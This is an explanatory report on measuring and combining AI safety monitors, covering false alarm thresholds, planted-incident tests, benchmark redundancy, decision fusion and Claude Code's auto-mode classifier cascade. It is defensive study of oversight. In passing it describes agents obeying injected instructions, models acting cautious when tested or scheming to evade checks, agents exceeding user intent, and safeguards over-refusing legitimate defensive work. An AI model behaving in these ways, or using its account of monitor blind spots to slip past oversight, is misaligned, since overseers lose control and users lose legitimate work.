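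This method keeps the false alarm rate below the limit on average across many samples, so an unlucky sample can still produce a threshold that is too low. Schirmer and colleagues also tested a stricter version, which needs more data but keeps the rate below the limit with a chosen level of confidence. Gao calculates that 95% confidence in a 5% limit requires at least 59 independent harmless cases, because a monitor with a higher false alarm rate would have less than a 5% chance of flagging none of them. By the same formula, the company's 0.5% limit requires 598 harmless runs. Reviewing them would cost about $6,000, a small amount compared with the weekly bill. But with only 598 runs, the threshold has to be as high as the most suspicious run's score, so the monitor might miss many incidents. A larger sample would allow a lower threshold.

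In the experiments, the false alarm rate of both versions stayed within the limit, but detection varied much more. *A Simpler Method to Monitor Models*, a summary of the study, reports that with a false alarm limit of 20%, the simpler version caught about 80% of a small model's wrong solutions to maths problems, on average about 35% of the way through the solution. At the same limit, it caught 99.5% of harmful outputs in one collection of conversations but only 32% in another, where a more complicated method caught 54%. Schirmer and colleagues attribute this difference to the scoring model, which developers had trained for the first kind of data but not the second.

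A 20% limit on false alarms would be useless to the company because it would mean about 200,000 false alerts and $2 million in reviews each week. Some of the detection rates above are therefore probably much too optimistic for a monitor that checks a million mostly harmless runs.

The guarantee also requires the runs used to set the threshold to resemble those the monitor sees later. Gao tested this with a small AI agent that read tool results containing hidden malicious instructions. The monitors checked the model's internal activity or the visible text for signs that the agent was about to obey the instructions. Gao set thresholds for a false alarm rate of at most 10% on one set of tasks, then tried them on new ones. The main monitors wrongly flagged 18.7% to 20.0% of the new harmless cases, which chance alone is very unlikely to explain. There were only 75 harmless cases and each covered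 ten attempts, so these figures don't translate directly to an agent that tries each task once.

One of Gao's monitors also shows why a good ranking score can mislead someone choosing a monitor. It scored a harmful attempt above a harmless one 92% of the time, but with the threshold set for a 5% false alarm rate, it detected none of the 38 cases that contained a harmful attempt. The ranking score averages over all possible thresholds, and most of them would raise far too many false alarms to be practical.

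If the company's false alarm rate doubled in the same way, the monitor would raise 5,000 more false alerts and cost $50,000 more each week. The company would notice quickly, because nearly all of its alerts are false and the weekly number of alerts therefore gives a good estimate of the false alarm rate. If runs are independent, that number should vary by only about 70 from week to week, so a jump from 5,000 to 5,500 would almost certainly mean that something had changed. A fall in the detection rate is much harder to notice, because missed incidents don't appear in any count.

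### What OpenAI's alert counts show

OpenAI has published alert counts from a much larger system. In March 2026, it reported using GPT-5.4 Thinking, then its most powerful model, to monitor nearly all the work of its internal coding agents. The monitor reads the full record of each run, including the agent's reasoning. Over tens of millions of runs, it raised about 1,000 alerts of moderate severity and none at the highest level.

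Even if every moderate alert in these counts was false, there was at most one false moderate alert per 10,000 runs, which is at most a fiftieth of the false alarm rate of the invented company's monitor. At that rate, the invented company would get no more than 100 such alerts a week. A strong monitor can evidently run at a very large scale without overwhelming its reviewers with serious alerts.

The detection rate could still be almost anything, because calculating it requires the number of incidents the monitor missed, which nobody knows. A thousand alerts could result if agents rarely misbehave and the monitor catches nearly every incident, or if they misbehave often and it misses most incidents.

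The zero at the highest level has the same weakness. If the monitor catches 80% of severe incidents, the chance that it would miss two out of two is only 4%, so there was probably at most one. If it catches 10%, there would still be a 5% chance of no alerts after 28 severe incidents. OpenAI says that the monitor flagged everything its employees had reported independently, but this is reassuring only about incidents obvious enough for an employee to notice. Planting runs with known harmful actions and counting how many the monitor flags would give a better estimate of its catch rate, although the planted runs may be easier to spot than real ones.

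### When false alarms block legitimate work

So far, each false alarm has taken ten minutes of a reviewer's time. Many monitors block the request instead, so a false alarm disrupts the user's work. At the company's precision, blocking would stop about 312 harmless runs for each incident. It would be worthwhile only if the benefit of preventing one incident outweighed the harm of wrongly stopping 312 runs.

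Anthropic deliberately sets its classifiers to trigger on some requests that it knows are probably harmless, according to *Redeploying Fable 5*, and it made this safety margin much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* reports that Fable 5 launched with almost all biology questions blocked, and a less capable model answered them instead. Anthropic expected many false alarms but accepted them because it judged that misuse in biology could be catastrophic. Blocking this broadly is worthwhile if the harm is large enough and the block really prevents it, though neither is easy to measure.

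People who defend computer systems are especially likely to trigger false alarms, because their requests look like an attacker's. *AI Safety as Denial-of-Service for Defenders* (Campbell, 2026) reports on 2,390 real prompts from a competition in which student teams protect live systems against professional attackers. Models refused 12.2% of the prompts, all of which were legitimate. The refusal rate was 43.8% for making systems more secure and 34.3% for analysing malware, but zero for analysing logs. Models were 2.72 times as likely to refuse prompts with words such as "exploit" or "payload", and saying that the work was defensive did not remove the effect. None of the prompts came from real attackers, so they can't be used to estimate how much harm the same caution prevents.

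These refusals can also hinder defenders during a real attack. In July 2026, AI agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Its staff tried to analyse the attack logs with leading commercial models, but the providers' safeguards blocked the requests because they contained real attack commands, according to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026). The staff switched to GLM-5.2, a model that anyone can download, and ran it on their own computers. In the student competition, log analysis was the only task without refusals, so a low false alarm rate in an exercise may not carry over to a real attack.

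Smaller incidents can also disrupt legitimate work. techtipsy's *Fuck your AI safeguards* (2026) is an angry account by an engineer who asked Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to look for security problems in the engineer's own product. Claude Code found one that needed a one-line fix, and then the safeguards stopped the work. Applying for an exemption meant sending an identity document and waiting several business days, with no guarantee of approval. The engineer points out that criminals can use models without safeguards. This objection is fair where such models are good enough for the attack, but weaker where only the most capable models would help.

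False alarms can also distort other measurements. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* describes independent tests of Fable 5 on the benchmark Agents' Last Exam, in which its safeguards passed some tasks to the older Opus 4.8. Fable 5 completed 22.8% of the tasks it handled itself, while the success rate on the diverted tasks was 17.6%. The combined score of 22.0% implies that the safeguards diverted about 15% of the tasks. This score describes what customers get, but it understates what Fable 5 can do, which an overseer needs to know to assess its dangers.

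Overseers sometimes cannot determine whether an alert was a false alarm. Tom's Guide's *Anthropic says it blocked researchers using Claude for possible bioweapon research* describes users who hid their location and the purpose of their work. One wanted help with a grant proposal to modify the chikungunya virus, which could have been legitimate research. Anthropic closed the accounts but could not determine what the researchers intended. An overseer with many such cases can only give a range for a monitor's precision, with the low end counting the unresolved alerts as false alarms and the high end counting them as real incidents.

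## Finding out whether a new measurement adds information

The company's estimates for five monitors assume that the monitors' errors are independent, so the company still has to find out how much a new measurement would add to the ones it already has.

### What free information is worth

In 1967, the statistician I. J. Good proved that free information can't lower the expected value of an ideal decision-maker's choice. According to *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence* (Torsell, 2024), Frank Ramsey had already written a version of this idea in an unpublished note, and Hosiasson published a similar argument in 1931.

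The proof is short. An ideal decision-maker takes the action with the highest expected value, the average of its possible outcomes weighted by their probabilities. If she looks at a measurement first, she can choose the best action for each result. She can also ignore the result and do what she would have done anyway, so looking can't make her worse off on average. In symbols,

value of a measurement = Σ P(*r*) × max EU(*a* | *r*) − max EU(*a*)

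The sum covers every possible result *r*, P(*r*) is the probability of that result, and max EU is the expected value of the best action *a*, with or without knowing *r*. The measurement's value is zero if the same action is best for every result.

Suppose an undetected incident costs the company $50,000 and a review prevents the loss. A run chosen at random has a 0.002% chance of being an incident, so the expected loss is $1 and a $10 review isn't worthwhile. If the first monitor raises an alert, the expected loss rises to about $160, so a review is worthwhile. If it doesn't, the expected loss falls to 20 cents. With the monitor, losses and reviews together cost about $250,000 a week instead of $1 million. The monitor therefore saves about $750,000 a week, far more than the $20,000 it costs to run. A second monitor that always agreed with the first would save nothing more, because it would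 never change which runs the company reviews.

Good's conditions rarely hold in practice. Ahmed and Salow explain in *Don't Look Now* that "free" means taking no money or time and giving up no other opportunities. A second monitor costs another $20,000 a week to run, and if its false alarms are independent of the first monitor's, they take about 830 hours to review. An ideal decision-maker would skip any alert that wasn't worth reading, but busy reviewers may read all of them more hastily, so an extra monitor can reduce the number of incidents they find.

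The proof also assumes that taking a measurement doesn't affect the thing that matters. This assumption often fails in AI oversight, because developers can train a model to do well on a known test, and some models behave differently when tested.

Free information can also hurt someone who meets both conditions. In an example from Ahmed and Salow, a person glances at an unmarked clock whose hand has 60 possible positions, and can only tell where it points to within one position. The person can bet that the position is odd or that it is even. Each bet costs 60 cents and pays $1 if it is right. If the hand is at 53, the glance leaves 52, 53 and 54 as possibilities. Two of these are even, so the person bets on even and loses. The same happens at every position, so it would be better not to look and not to bet. The example only works if people can be unsure what exactly they have seen, which some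 philosophers deny.

*Can free evidence be bad?* argues that Good's result also fails for people with imprecise beliefs, at least under the existing decision theories it considers plausible. An overseer who knows only that the base rate is between one in a million and one in 10,000 may have such beliefs. But money and reviewers' time are much bigger problems for the company.

### Diminishing returns from similar scores

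Suppose the company averages *n* suspicion scores for each run. Each score has an error with variance σ², and the errors of any two scores have a correlation of ρ. The error of the average then has a variance of

σ² × (1 + (*n* − 1)ρ) / *n*

The average of *m* independent scores would have an error variance of σ²/*m*. Setting the two equal gives the number of independent scores that the *n* correlated ones are worth:

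*m* = *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)ρ)

Ten scores with a pairwise correlation of ρ = 0.5 provide only as much information as about 1.8 independent scores. Adding more hardly helps, because the equivalent number of independent scores can never exceed 1/ρ, which is 2 in this case.

| Number of scores | ρ = 0.1 | ρ = 0.3 | ρ = 0.5 | ρ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.8 | 1.5 | 1.3 | 1.05 |
| 5 | 3.6 | 2.3 | 1.7 | 1.09 |
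| 10 | 5.3 | 2.7 | 1.8 | 1.10 |
| 40 | 8.2 | 3.1 | 1.95 | 1.11 |
| Upper limit | 10 | 3.3 | 2 | 1.11 |

Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, found that dependent information sources are equivalent to a smaller number of independent ones, and that the value of each additional source can fall very quickly.

In this formula, ρ is the correlation between the measurements' errors, which can differ greatly from the correlation between their scores. Two good thermometers show nearly the same readings all year because both follow the temperature, but their small errors may be unrelated. An overseer who uses the correlation between two benchmarks' scores in the formula will therefore often get the wrong answer. Estimating the correlation between errors requires knowing the true values.

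For monitors that raise alerts, what matters is how often they miss the same incidents. If two monitors each miss 20% of incidents and their misses have a correlation of *c*, the share that both miss is

0.2 × 0.2 + *c* × 0.2 × 0.8

If the two monitors' misses are independent, both miss 4% of incidents, and the second monitor catches 3.2 additional incidents a week. A correlation of 0.5 between their misses raises the share missed by both to 12% and reduces the additional catches to 1.6 a week. If the false alarms are still independent, each additional incident caught costs about $43,600, twice as much as with independent misses.

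The company can use this to set a minimum catch rate for the second monitor. The monitor adds about $70,000 to the weekly bill, so at $50,000 per incident it has to catch at least 1.4 of the four incidents that the first one misses, or 35%. If the first monitor had already flagged every harmless run that the second one flags, the second would add no false alerts and would have to catch only 10% of the missed incidents.

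### How much benchmarks overlap

Researchers have mostly studied redundancy in benchmarks, using the scores of many models. Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, tested 192 language models on eight safety benchmarks with 5,255 questions in total. Item response theory is a statistical method from human testing. It gives each model an ability θ and each question a difficulty *b* and a discrimination *a*, and estimates all three from the answers. The probability that a model gives the safe answer is then

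1 / (1 + e^(−*a*(θ − *b*)))

If a model's ability equals a question's difficulty, this probability is 50%. The larger *a* is, the more sharply the question separates models below that level from models above it.

After estimating each model's ability on each benchmark, Fonseca Rivera and colleagues applied factor analysis to the 134 models with complete scores. Factor analysis is a method for finding a few underlying abilities that could explain why scores on different benchmarks rise and fall together. One ability explained 47% of the variation between models, two explained 69% and three 77%. They use three but acknowledge that they can't cleanly decide between two and three.

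| Ability | Benchmarks | What scores the answers |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal strictness | HarmBench, SORRY-Bench, AHB, OR-Bench-Hard (reversed) | Language models |
| Truthfulness | TruthfulQA, Do-Not-Answer | Smaller trained scoring models |
| Contextual harm | AdvBench, Health-ORSC | Programs that match phrases |

Scores on HarmBench and SORRY-Bench have a correlation of 0.89, so running both adds little information about how models compare. OR-Bench-Hard measures whether models answer harmless questions that look harmful, and its correlations with those two benchmarks are between −0.67 and −0.77. A model can raise its average score across the eight benchmarks by refusing more requests of every kind, because refusals raise scores on more of the benchmarks than they lower.

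The benchmarks' descriptions don't reliably indicate which group they belong to. Do-Not-Answer and AdvBench both test whether models refuse harmful requests, as HarmBench does, but each belongs to a different group. The groups match the scoring methods exactly. With only eight benchmarks this could be a coincidence, but some of the apparent abilities may partly reflect how the answers are scored.

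In *BenchScope*, Sha and Zhao (2026) offer a quicker way to count independent signals. They split the variation in models' scores into unrelated directions and calculate each direction's share *s* of the total. The number of signals is 1 / Σ*s*². Two directions with equal shares count as 2 signals, while shares of 90% and 10% count as 1.2. The six benchmarks on the Open LLM Leaderboard count as about 1.7 signals, based on scores for 4,576 models.

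Two of the six, BBH and MMLU-Pro, rank the models almost identically, with a correlation of 0.96. Dropping MMLU-Pro changes the count by less than 0.02, but it moves the top model down to fourth place and shifts 1,477 models by more than 100 places. A nearly redundant test can still determine which model comes first when the leading models are close together, partly because adding or removing a test changes the weight of each ability in the average.

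Even these low counts may be too high. BigCodeBench, a programming benchmark, has a raw count of 29, but only eight or nine directions stood out from chance when Sha and Zhao compared its data with randomly shuffled data. When they split the models into random halves, only two or three directions appeared reliably in both.

A single count doesn't help an overseer choose which test to add next. Navasardyan and Davtyan (2026), in *A Statistical Audit of Physical-AI Benchmark Redundancy*, address this with scores for 51 models on 12 benchmarks of spatial and robotic skills. They build up a set one benchmark at a time, always adding the one with the highest value of

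spread of its scores × (1 − *R*²)

where *R*² is the share of its variation that the benchmarks already in the set can predict. The first four choices provide 78.5% of the total value of all 12. Where2Place has the second-largest spread, but the procedure passes over it three times because the first choice, RefSpatial-Bench, measures nearly the same skill. A test that is very useful on its own can therefore add little to a particular set.

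### Why tests agree in one study and disagree in another

Other researchers have found much less agreement between safety tests. Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks and analysed 48 of the benchmarks, excluding those that barely separated the models or had formatting problems. They gave benchmarks with similar aims the same label, such as "reasoning" or "refusal". Ability benchmarks with the same label usually ranked models similarly. But for refusal, bias and the detection of unsafe content, correlations between benchmarks with the same label were often close to zero or negative.

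One reason is the format of the tests. In a statistical comparison, Desai and colleagues found that sharing a scoring format raised the correlation between two benchmarks about twice as much as sharing a label. When they divided the formats only into tests graded by a language model and all others, sharing a label no longer raised the correlation. An overseer who adds a second refusal test in a different format may therefore see a low correlation that has little to do with safety.

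A benchmark's name can also misdescribe what it measures. BBQ, a bias benchmark, includes questions such as which of two people who go to the gym together is strong. The right answer is that the text doesn't provide enough information to tell. A model might answer "John" because it is biased or because it reasons badly. Models' accuracy on BBQ correlates more strongly with their results on reasoning tests than with their results on other bias tests. According to Desai and colleagues, BBQ is often the only bias benchmark for which companies report results on new commercial models.

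The correlation between two tests also depends on which models are included. In one set of 188 models, Sha and Zhao found a correlation of −0.64 between MATH, a mathematics test, and MuSR, a reasoning test. Across all 4,576 models, it was about +0.5. The full collection includes many small models that do badly on both tests, which pushes the correlation up, while most of the 188 are fairly large. An overseer should calculate correlations using the kind of models the company is choosing between.

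With few models, chance alone can produce a strong correlation. Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Safety, or Just Capability?*, ran up to 22 models on four agent-safety benchmarks. After seven models, two of the benchmarks appeared to trade off, with a correlation of −0.64. Models that were good at recognising harmless runs on R-Judge, where they assess records of agents' work, seemed more willing to carry out harmful tasks on AgentHarm. With 18 models, the correlation was +0.02. When Wang and colleagues drew random groups of seven from those 18, a quarter of the groups had a correlation of at least 0.5 in either direction.

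The larger sample still showed that the benchmarks can't replace one another. Llama-3.1-8B had the best safety score of the 18 models on AgentHarm, but on R-Judge it recognised only 4% of harmless runs as harmless, the worst result. AgentHarm counts a failed attempt at a harmful task as safe, so a weak model can score well without refusing anything. Wang and colleagues point out that the benchmarks test different behaviours, so conflicting results don't make any of them invalid. AgentHarm scores did correlate with scores on a separate test of whether models give harmful help when users try to trick them. The correlation was 0.72 across 19 models after adjustment for general knowledge, though the plausible range ran from 0.17 to 0.97.

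Noise can also make a test look more original than it is. The correlation that an overseer sees is roughly

true correlation × √(reliability of test 1 × reliability of test 2)

where reliability is the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between models. If half the variation in each test is noise, two tests of exactly the same ability will have a correlation of only 0.5. Navasardyan and Davtyan acknowledge that some of the benchmarks that look most distinctive in their data may simply be noisy. Their selection method can't tell the difference, so it may favour a noisy test over a precise one.

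To check for noise, an overseer can repeat the new test, or split its questions into two halves, and see whether the results agree. If they don't, a low correlation with other tests is no evidence of new information. If they do, the test measures something the others don't, but that could still be irrelevant, such as skill at multiple-choice questions. To find out whether the new information is useful, the overseer has to check the test's results against cases where the right answer is known.

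### Testing a monitor with planted incidents

The company can create such cases itself. Its staff have an agent carry out harmful actions in a copy of the company's systems, then mix the records of those runs with ordinary ones. The current monitor and the candidate both read everything, but nobody acts on the candidate's alerts yet. The company counts the planted incidents that the current monitor misses and the candidate catches. It also counts the ordinary runs that only the candidate flags. At the company's base rate, 10,000 ordinary runs contain 0.2 incidents on average, so it can treat all of them as harmless. The results might look like this:

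| | Planted incidents | Ordinary runs |
|---|---|---|
| Current monitor flags | 80 | 50 |
| Only the candidate flags | 12 | 40 |
| Neither flags | 8 | 9,910 |
| Total | 100 | 10,000 |

The candidate catches 12 of the 20 planted incidents that the current monitor misses, or 60%. If the same holds for real incidents, it will catch 2.4 more incidents a week and raise 4,000 more false alerts. Running it and reviewing its alerts will cost about $60,000 a week, or $25,000 per additional incident caught, so it is worth buying if catching an incident is worth $50,000.

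This calculation counts only the incidents that the current monitor misses, whatever the candidate's overall detection rate. Suppose the current monitor catches 80 of 100 planted incidents. A candidate that catches 90, including all of those 80, adds only ten. One that catches only 30 adds 16 if 16 of its catches are among the 20 that the current monitor misses.

Without the count of false alerts, the test would favour a monitor that flags everything. R-Judge has this weakness even though its main score, F1, is the harmonic mean of the detection rate and precision. If a share π of the cases are unsafe, a model that always answers "unsafe" gets an F1 score of 2π / (1 + π), which is 0.690 on R-Judge, where 52.7% of the cases are unsafe. Wang and colleagues found that five of 21 real models scored lower, although all five could partly tell safe runs from unsafe ones. At the company's base rate,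 always answering "unsafe" would score 0.00004.

Researchers can test evaluations in the same way, by planting a fault in a model instead of an incident in a run. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues told models that they were being tested and should be as cautious as possible, to imitate a model that hides its normal behaviour. They then tried two ways of detecting this: checking for unlikely patterns of answers, such as failing easy questions while passing hard ones, and comparing a model's estimated ability with its earlier results.

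When the models were cautious on every question, the pattern check caught 35% of cases and the comparison with earlier results caught 84%. Together they caught at least 94%, compared with about 90% if their misses had been independent. They complement each other because uniform caution shifts a model's overall level without making its answers look inconsistent. The pattern check did much better when the models were cautious only on some questions, catching 90% to 97% of cases with its threshold set to flag 10% of genuine models. The comparison with earlier results will add some false alarms of its own. A company looking for a second monitor might likewise have more success with one that uses a different kind of evidence, such as system logs instead of the agent's reasoning.

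### What a small number of planted incidents can show

Although the company planted 100 incidents, only the 20 that its current monitor missed provide information about what the candidate adds. If the candidate catches none of them, its true catch rate on such incidents could still be about 14%, because a monitor with that rate has a 5% chance of catching none:

(1 − 0.14)^20 ≈ 0.05

Whether this is good enough depends on the cost of an incident. If an incident costs $50,000, the candidate has to catch at least 30% of the missed incidents to justify 4,000 additional false alerts a week, so catching none of 20 is enough to reject it. If an incident costs $500,000, catching 3% would be enough. Ruling that out would require the candidate to catch none of about 100 missed incidents, which means planting about 500 incidents.

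Intermediate results are harder to interpret. If the candidate catches seven of the 20, the 95% confidence interval for its catch rate runs from 15% to 59%, so the company can't tell whether it meets the 30% standard. With 12 catches, the interval runs from 36% to 81%, so the candidate clearly meets it. Because the company is testing four candidates, the best result will probably be partly due to luck, and it would be sensible to retest the winner on newly planted incidents before buying it.

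More planted incidents won't help if they differ from real ones. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues warn that models following an instruction to be cautious may be easier to catch than models that scheme and vary their answers more cleverly. Their experiments included no model trained to evade the checks. The company's staff face a similar problem, because they can only plant incidents they have thought of, and they may have designed the monitors with those incidents in mind.

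This can reverse the decision. Suppose the candidate catches 80% of the blunt incidents that the current monitor misses, but only 10% of the subtle ones. If the missed planted incidents are three-quarters blunt, the candidate will catch about 62% of them. If the missed real incidents are three-quarters subtle, it will catch only about 28%, which is below the 30% standard. The company should therefore record results separately for each type of incident and have people who didn't build the monitors plant some of the incidents. It should also try the candidate on any real incidents found in other ways, such as through customer complaints, although these will tend to be the more obvious ones.

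The results also apply only to the current set of monitors. If the company buys the candidate that caught 12 of the 20, only eight missed incidents remain for testing the other three. To have 20 again, it would need to plant about 250 incidents in total. Testing whether another monitor would help therefore becomes more expensive as the company's monitors improve.

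## Combining several monitors into one decision

The company needs a rule that turns its monitors' alerts into one decision about whether a reviewer opens a run. The any-alert rule, which sends a run to review if any monitor flags it, catches the most problem runs but also raises the most false alerts. Other rules require alerts from several monitors, give some monitors more weight, or use a cascade, in which an expensive monitor checks only the runs that a cheap one flags.

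### Counting alerts

The company could have a reviewer open a run only if at least *k* of its *n* monitors flag it. *Heart Rate Variability and Respiration Signal as Diagnostic Tools* (2016), which combines several detectors of sepsis in newborn babies, treats "any", "all" and "majority" as special cases of this rule. If the monitors' errors are independent and each monitor flags a share *p* of runs, the share that at least *k* of them flag is

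Σ C(*n*, *j*) × *p*^*j* × (1 − *p*)^(*n* − *j*), summed from *j* = *k* to *j* = *n*

where C(*n*, *j*) is the number of ways to choose *j* monitors out of *n*. For the company, *p* is 80% for incidents and 0.5% for harmless runs. At its usual prices, five monitors give these weekly results:

| Monitors that must flag a run | Incidents caught | False alerts | Weekly cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any one | 19.99 | 24,750 | $348,000 |
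| Two | 19.9 | 248 | $102,700 |
| Three (majority) | 18.8 | 1.2 | $100,200 |
| Four | 14.7 | 0.003 | $100,100 |
| All five | 6.6 | 0.000003 | $100,100 |

The majority rule catches 18.8 of the 20 incidents with about one false alert a week, whereas a single monitor catches 16 with 5,000 false alerts a week. The majority rule produces so few false alerts because a harmless run reaches a reviewer only if at least three monitors independently make a mistake about it, which happens about once in 800,000 runs. Requiring all five monitors to agree catches far fewer incidents, because if any one of them misses an incident, the rule misses it too.

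If the company required two alerts instead of a majority, it would catch one more incident a week and pay only about $2,500 more for reviews. It should also choose the monitors' thresholds together with the rule. If suspicion scores follow bell curves, as in the earlier example, the company could lower each threshold until every monitor flags 2% of harmless runs and 91% of incidents. The majority rule would then catch 19.9 incidents with 78 false alerts, a third as many as the two-alert rule produces at the original thresholds.

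### When the monitors make the same mistakes

Now suppose that every monitor flags the same 4,000 harmless runs a week, perhaps because the agents in them delete old backups. Each also flags 1,000 other harmless runs at random, so its false alarm rate is still 0.5%. The majority rule now raises about 4,000 false alerts a week instead of one.

Misses can overlap too. If three of the 20 incidents look harmless to every monitor, and each monitor misses one of the other 17 on average, its detection rate is still 80%. With both kinds of overlap, the results are:

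| Monitors that must flag a run | Incidents caught | False alerts | Weekly cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any one | 17.0 | 8,990 | $190,100 |
| Two | 17.0 | 4,010 | $140,300 |
| Three (majority) | 17.0 | 4,000 | $140,200 |
| Four | 16.5 | 4,000 | $140,200 |
| All five | 12.6 | 4,000 | $140,100 |

Each monitor has the same two rates in both tables, so the company's gain from combining them depends on how their errors overlap. If the errors are independent, adding four monitors and using the majority rule costs about $10,600 for each additional incident caught. With the overlap, it costs about $72,000, more than the $50,000 an undetected incident costs the company.

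The company can check fairly cheaply which table is more accurate. Applying all five monitors to 10,000 ordinary runs costs $1,000. If the errors are independent, practically none of those runs will get three or more alerts, but with the overlap above, about 40 will. The company can also plant 100 incidents. With the overlap above, all five monitors would miss about 15 of them, compared with practically none if the misses are independent.

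If most of the 4,000 runs have a recognisable cause, such as a nightly clean-up job, the company may be better off exempting that job than looking for a cleverer rule. But a real incident can go unnoticed in any job that is exempted.

### The Neyman–Pearson lemma

Counting alerts treats all monitors as equally trustworthy. To use monitors of different quality, the company can rank runs by their likelihood ratio:

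likelihood ratio = probability of these alerts if the run is an incident / probability of these alerts if it is harmless

In 1933, the statisticians Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson published the Neyman–Pearson lemma. It states that, for a fixed false alarm rate, flagging the cases with the highest likelihood ratios detects at least as much as any other rule.

Suppose the company combines its current monitor with a program that checks system logs. The log check catches only 50% of incidents but flags just 0.01% of harmless runs. If their errors are independent, there are four possible results in an average week:

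| Which monitor flags the run | Incidents | Harmless runs | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 8 | 0.5 | 800,000 |
| Only the log check | 2 | 99.5 | 1,005 |
| Only the current monitor | 8 | 4,999 | 80 |
| Neither | 2 | 994,881 | 0.1 |

If the reviewers can handle 100 false alerts a week, they should open every run that the log check flags, whether or not the current monitor also flags it. They will find ten incidents. If they instead opened the runs that both flag and spent the rest of their time on runs that only the current monitor flags, they would find about 8.2, even though the current monitor catches more incidents overall. If they can handle 2,600 false alerts a week, they should also open a random half of the runs that only the current monitor flags, which brings the total to 14 incidents.

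The lemma holds because the likelihood ratio measures how much detection is gained per false alert. Compared with flagging the cases with the highest ratios first, any other rule with the same number of false alerts must leave out some cases with a higher ratio to include others with a lower one, so it can't detect more.

The lemma gives the best order, but the size of the budget depends on the base rate and on costs. For the company, a $10 review is worthwhile if it has more than a 0.02% chance of preventing a $50,000 loss. Since the base rate is 0.002%, the likelihood ratio has to be above 10. With the five identical monitors and independent errors, two alerts give a ratio of about 208 and one alert gives only 0.26, so the two-alert rule does best in the first table. A run that only one monitor flags is less suspicious than a run chosen at random, because its ratio is below 1.

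### A weighted score

For independent monitors, the likelihood ratio of a run is the product of one factor per monitor. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, so each monitor adds a fixed number of points:

points for an alert = log(detection rate / false alarm rate)

points for no alert = log((1 − detection rate) / (1 − false alarm rate))

In base-10 logarithms, an alert from the current monitor adds 2.2 points and no alert subtracts 0.7. An alert from the log check adds 3.7 points and no alert subtracts 0.3. A run that only the log check flags therefore gets 3.7 − 0.7 = 3.0 points, which corresponds to the ratio of about 1,000 in the table. *Distributed Detection and Estimation in Wireless Sensor Networks* (2013) derives the same weighted sum for sensors that each send a yes-or-no signal to a central computer, with larger weights for more reliable sensors.

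Engineers call this the Chair–Varshney rule. According to *Decision Fusion in Wireless Networks* (2026), it is optimal only if the error rates are known and the decisions are independent given whether the event has happened. Even then, it is optimal only among rules that use the monitors' yes-or-no answers. A suspicion score just below a monitor's threshold counts the same as a very low one, so combining the original scores can work better.

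If errors overlap, the company needs to know how often each pattern of alerts occurs. *On Generalized Optimal Hard Decision Fusion* (2017) points out that *N* detectors have 2^*N* possible patterns, or 32 for the company's five monitors. If errors are independent, the company can calculate the probability of every pattern from ten rates, two per monitor. Otherwise, it has to estimate 31 probabilities for incidents and 31 for harmless runs. A hundred planted incidents are too few for that, since many patterns will appear once or not at all. *Fusion of Correlated Decisions Using Regular Vine Copulas* (2018) also notes that earlier optimal rules for correlated decisions all needed some prior information about how the sensors' observations or decisions are related.

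A simple counting rule may therefore work better than a weighted score with badly estimated weights. The company can compare rules by applying each one to the alerts recorded in the same test, without running the monitors again. It should choose the rule using one half of the planted incidents and check it on the other half.

### Cascades

A cascade in which an expensive monitor must confirm a cheap one's alerts produces exactly the same alerts as a rule that requires both monitors to flag a case. Its detection rate can't exceed the cheap monitor's, because the expensive monitor never runs on the incidents that the cheap one misses.

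Suppose the company adds a strong model that costs $2 per run. Using it on all runs would cost $2 million a week, but using it only on the 5,016 runs that the current monitor flags costs about $10,000. If the strong model clears 90% of the false alarms and still flags 95% of the incidents, reviewers see about 500 false alerts and the company catches 15.2 incidents. Before counting missed incidents, the total cost falls from $70,000 to $35,000 a week. But the company misses 0.8 more incidents a week, which costs it $40,000, so this cascade is slightly worse than the single monitor.

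The cascade is worthwhile if the company also makes the cheap monitor more sensitive. At a threshold that flags 2% of harmless runs, the cheap monitor catches 91% of incidents. The strong model then reads about 20,000 runs and passes on 2,000 false alarms and 17.4 incidents. This costs about $80,000 a week, $10,000 more than the single monitor, and catches 1.4 more incidents.

*Combining Cost Constrained Runtime Monitors for AI Safety* (NeurIPS 2025) gives a general method for choosing which monitors to run and which outputs to intervene on when monitoring and intervening both cost money.

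The first monitor can also be unsuitable for some cases. *Parallax* (2026) describes a security system for agents that has a fast classifier and a slower evaluator with access to more context. When the classifier checked every type of action, the system blocked 18 of 50 legitimate actions. The classifier caused 14 of these errors because its training data consisted of a different kind of text. When the system sent the troublesome types of action straight to the slower evaluator, it blocked none of the 50. The actual false alarm rate could still be about 6%, and these figures don't show whether the change let more harmful actions through.

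### The classifier in Claude Code's auto mode

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (March 2026) describes a mode in which a cascade, instead of the user, decides whether each action may go ahead. Claude Code allows actions that can't change anything, such as reading files, without a check. It also allows edits inside the user's project, which the user can review later. A classifier checks everything else, including shell commands, web requests and changes to files outside the project.

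Both stages of the classifier use Claude Sonnet 4.6 and receive the user's messages and the agent's actions, but not the agent's explanations. The first stage outputs only yes or no and is instructed to block if in doubt. If its answer is to block the action, the second stage reasons about the same material before deciding. Only the final instruction differs between the stages, so the second can reuse most of the first one's computation.

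Anthropic tested the cascade on three sets of actions:

| Test set | Measure | First stage alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 real actions from employees' use | False alarm rate | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| 52 real actions that went beyond what the user wanted | Share missed | 6.6% | 17% |
| 1,000 synthetic attempts to leak data | Share missed | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The second stage removes about 95% of the first stage's false alarms. It also wrongly clears about 11% of the real harmful actions that the first stage catches, and 4% of the synthetic ones. Calculated from the real actions, the likelihood ratio is about 11 for a first-stage alert and about 208 for one that the second stage confirms.

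Whether this trade is worthwhile depends on the base rate, which Anthropic doesn't give. If one action in 10,000 were harmful, the second stage would avoid about 7,800 false alarms for each additional harmful action it let through. If one in 100 were harmful, it would avoid only about 77.

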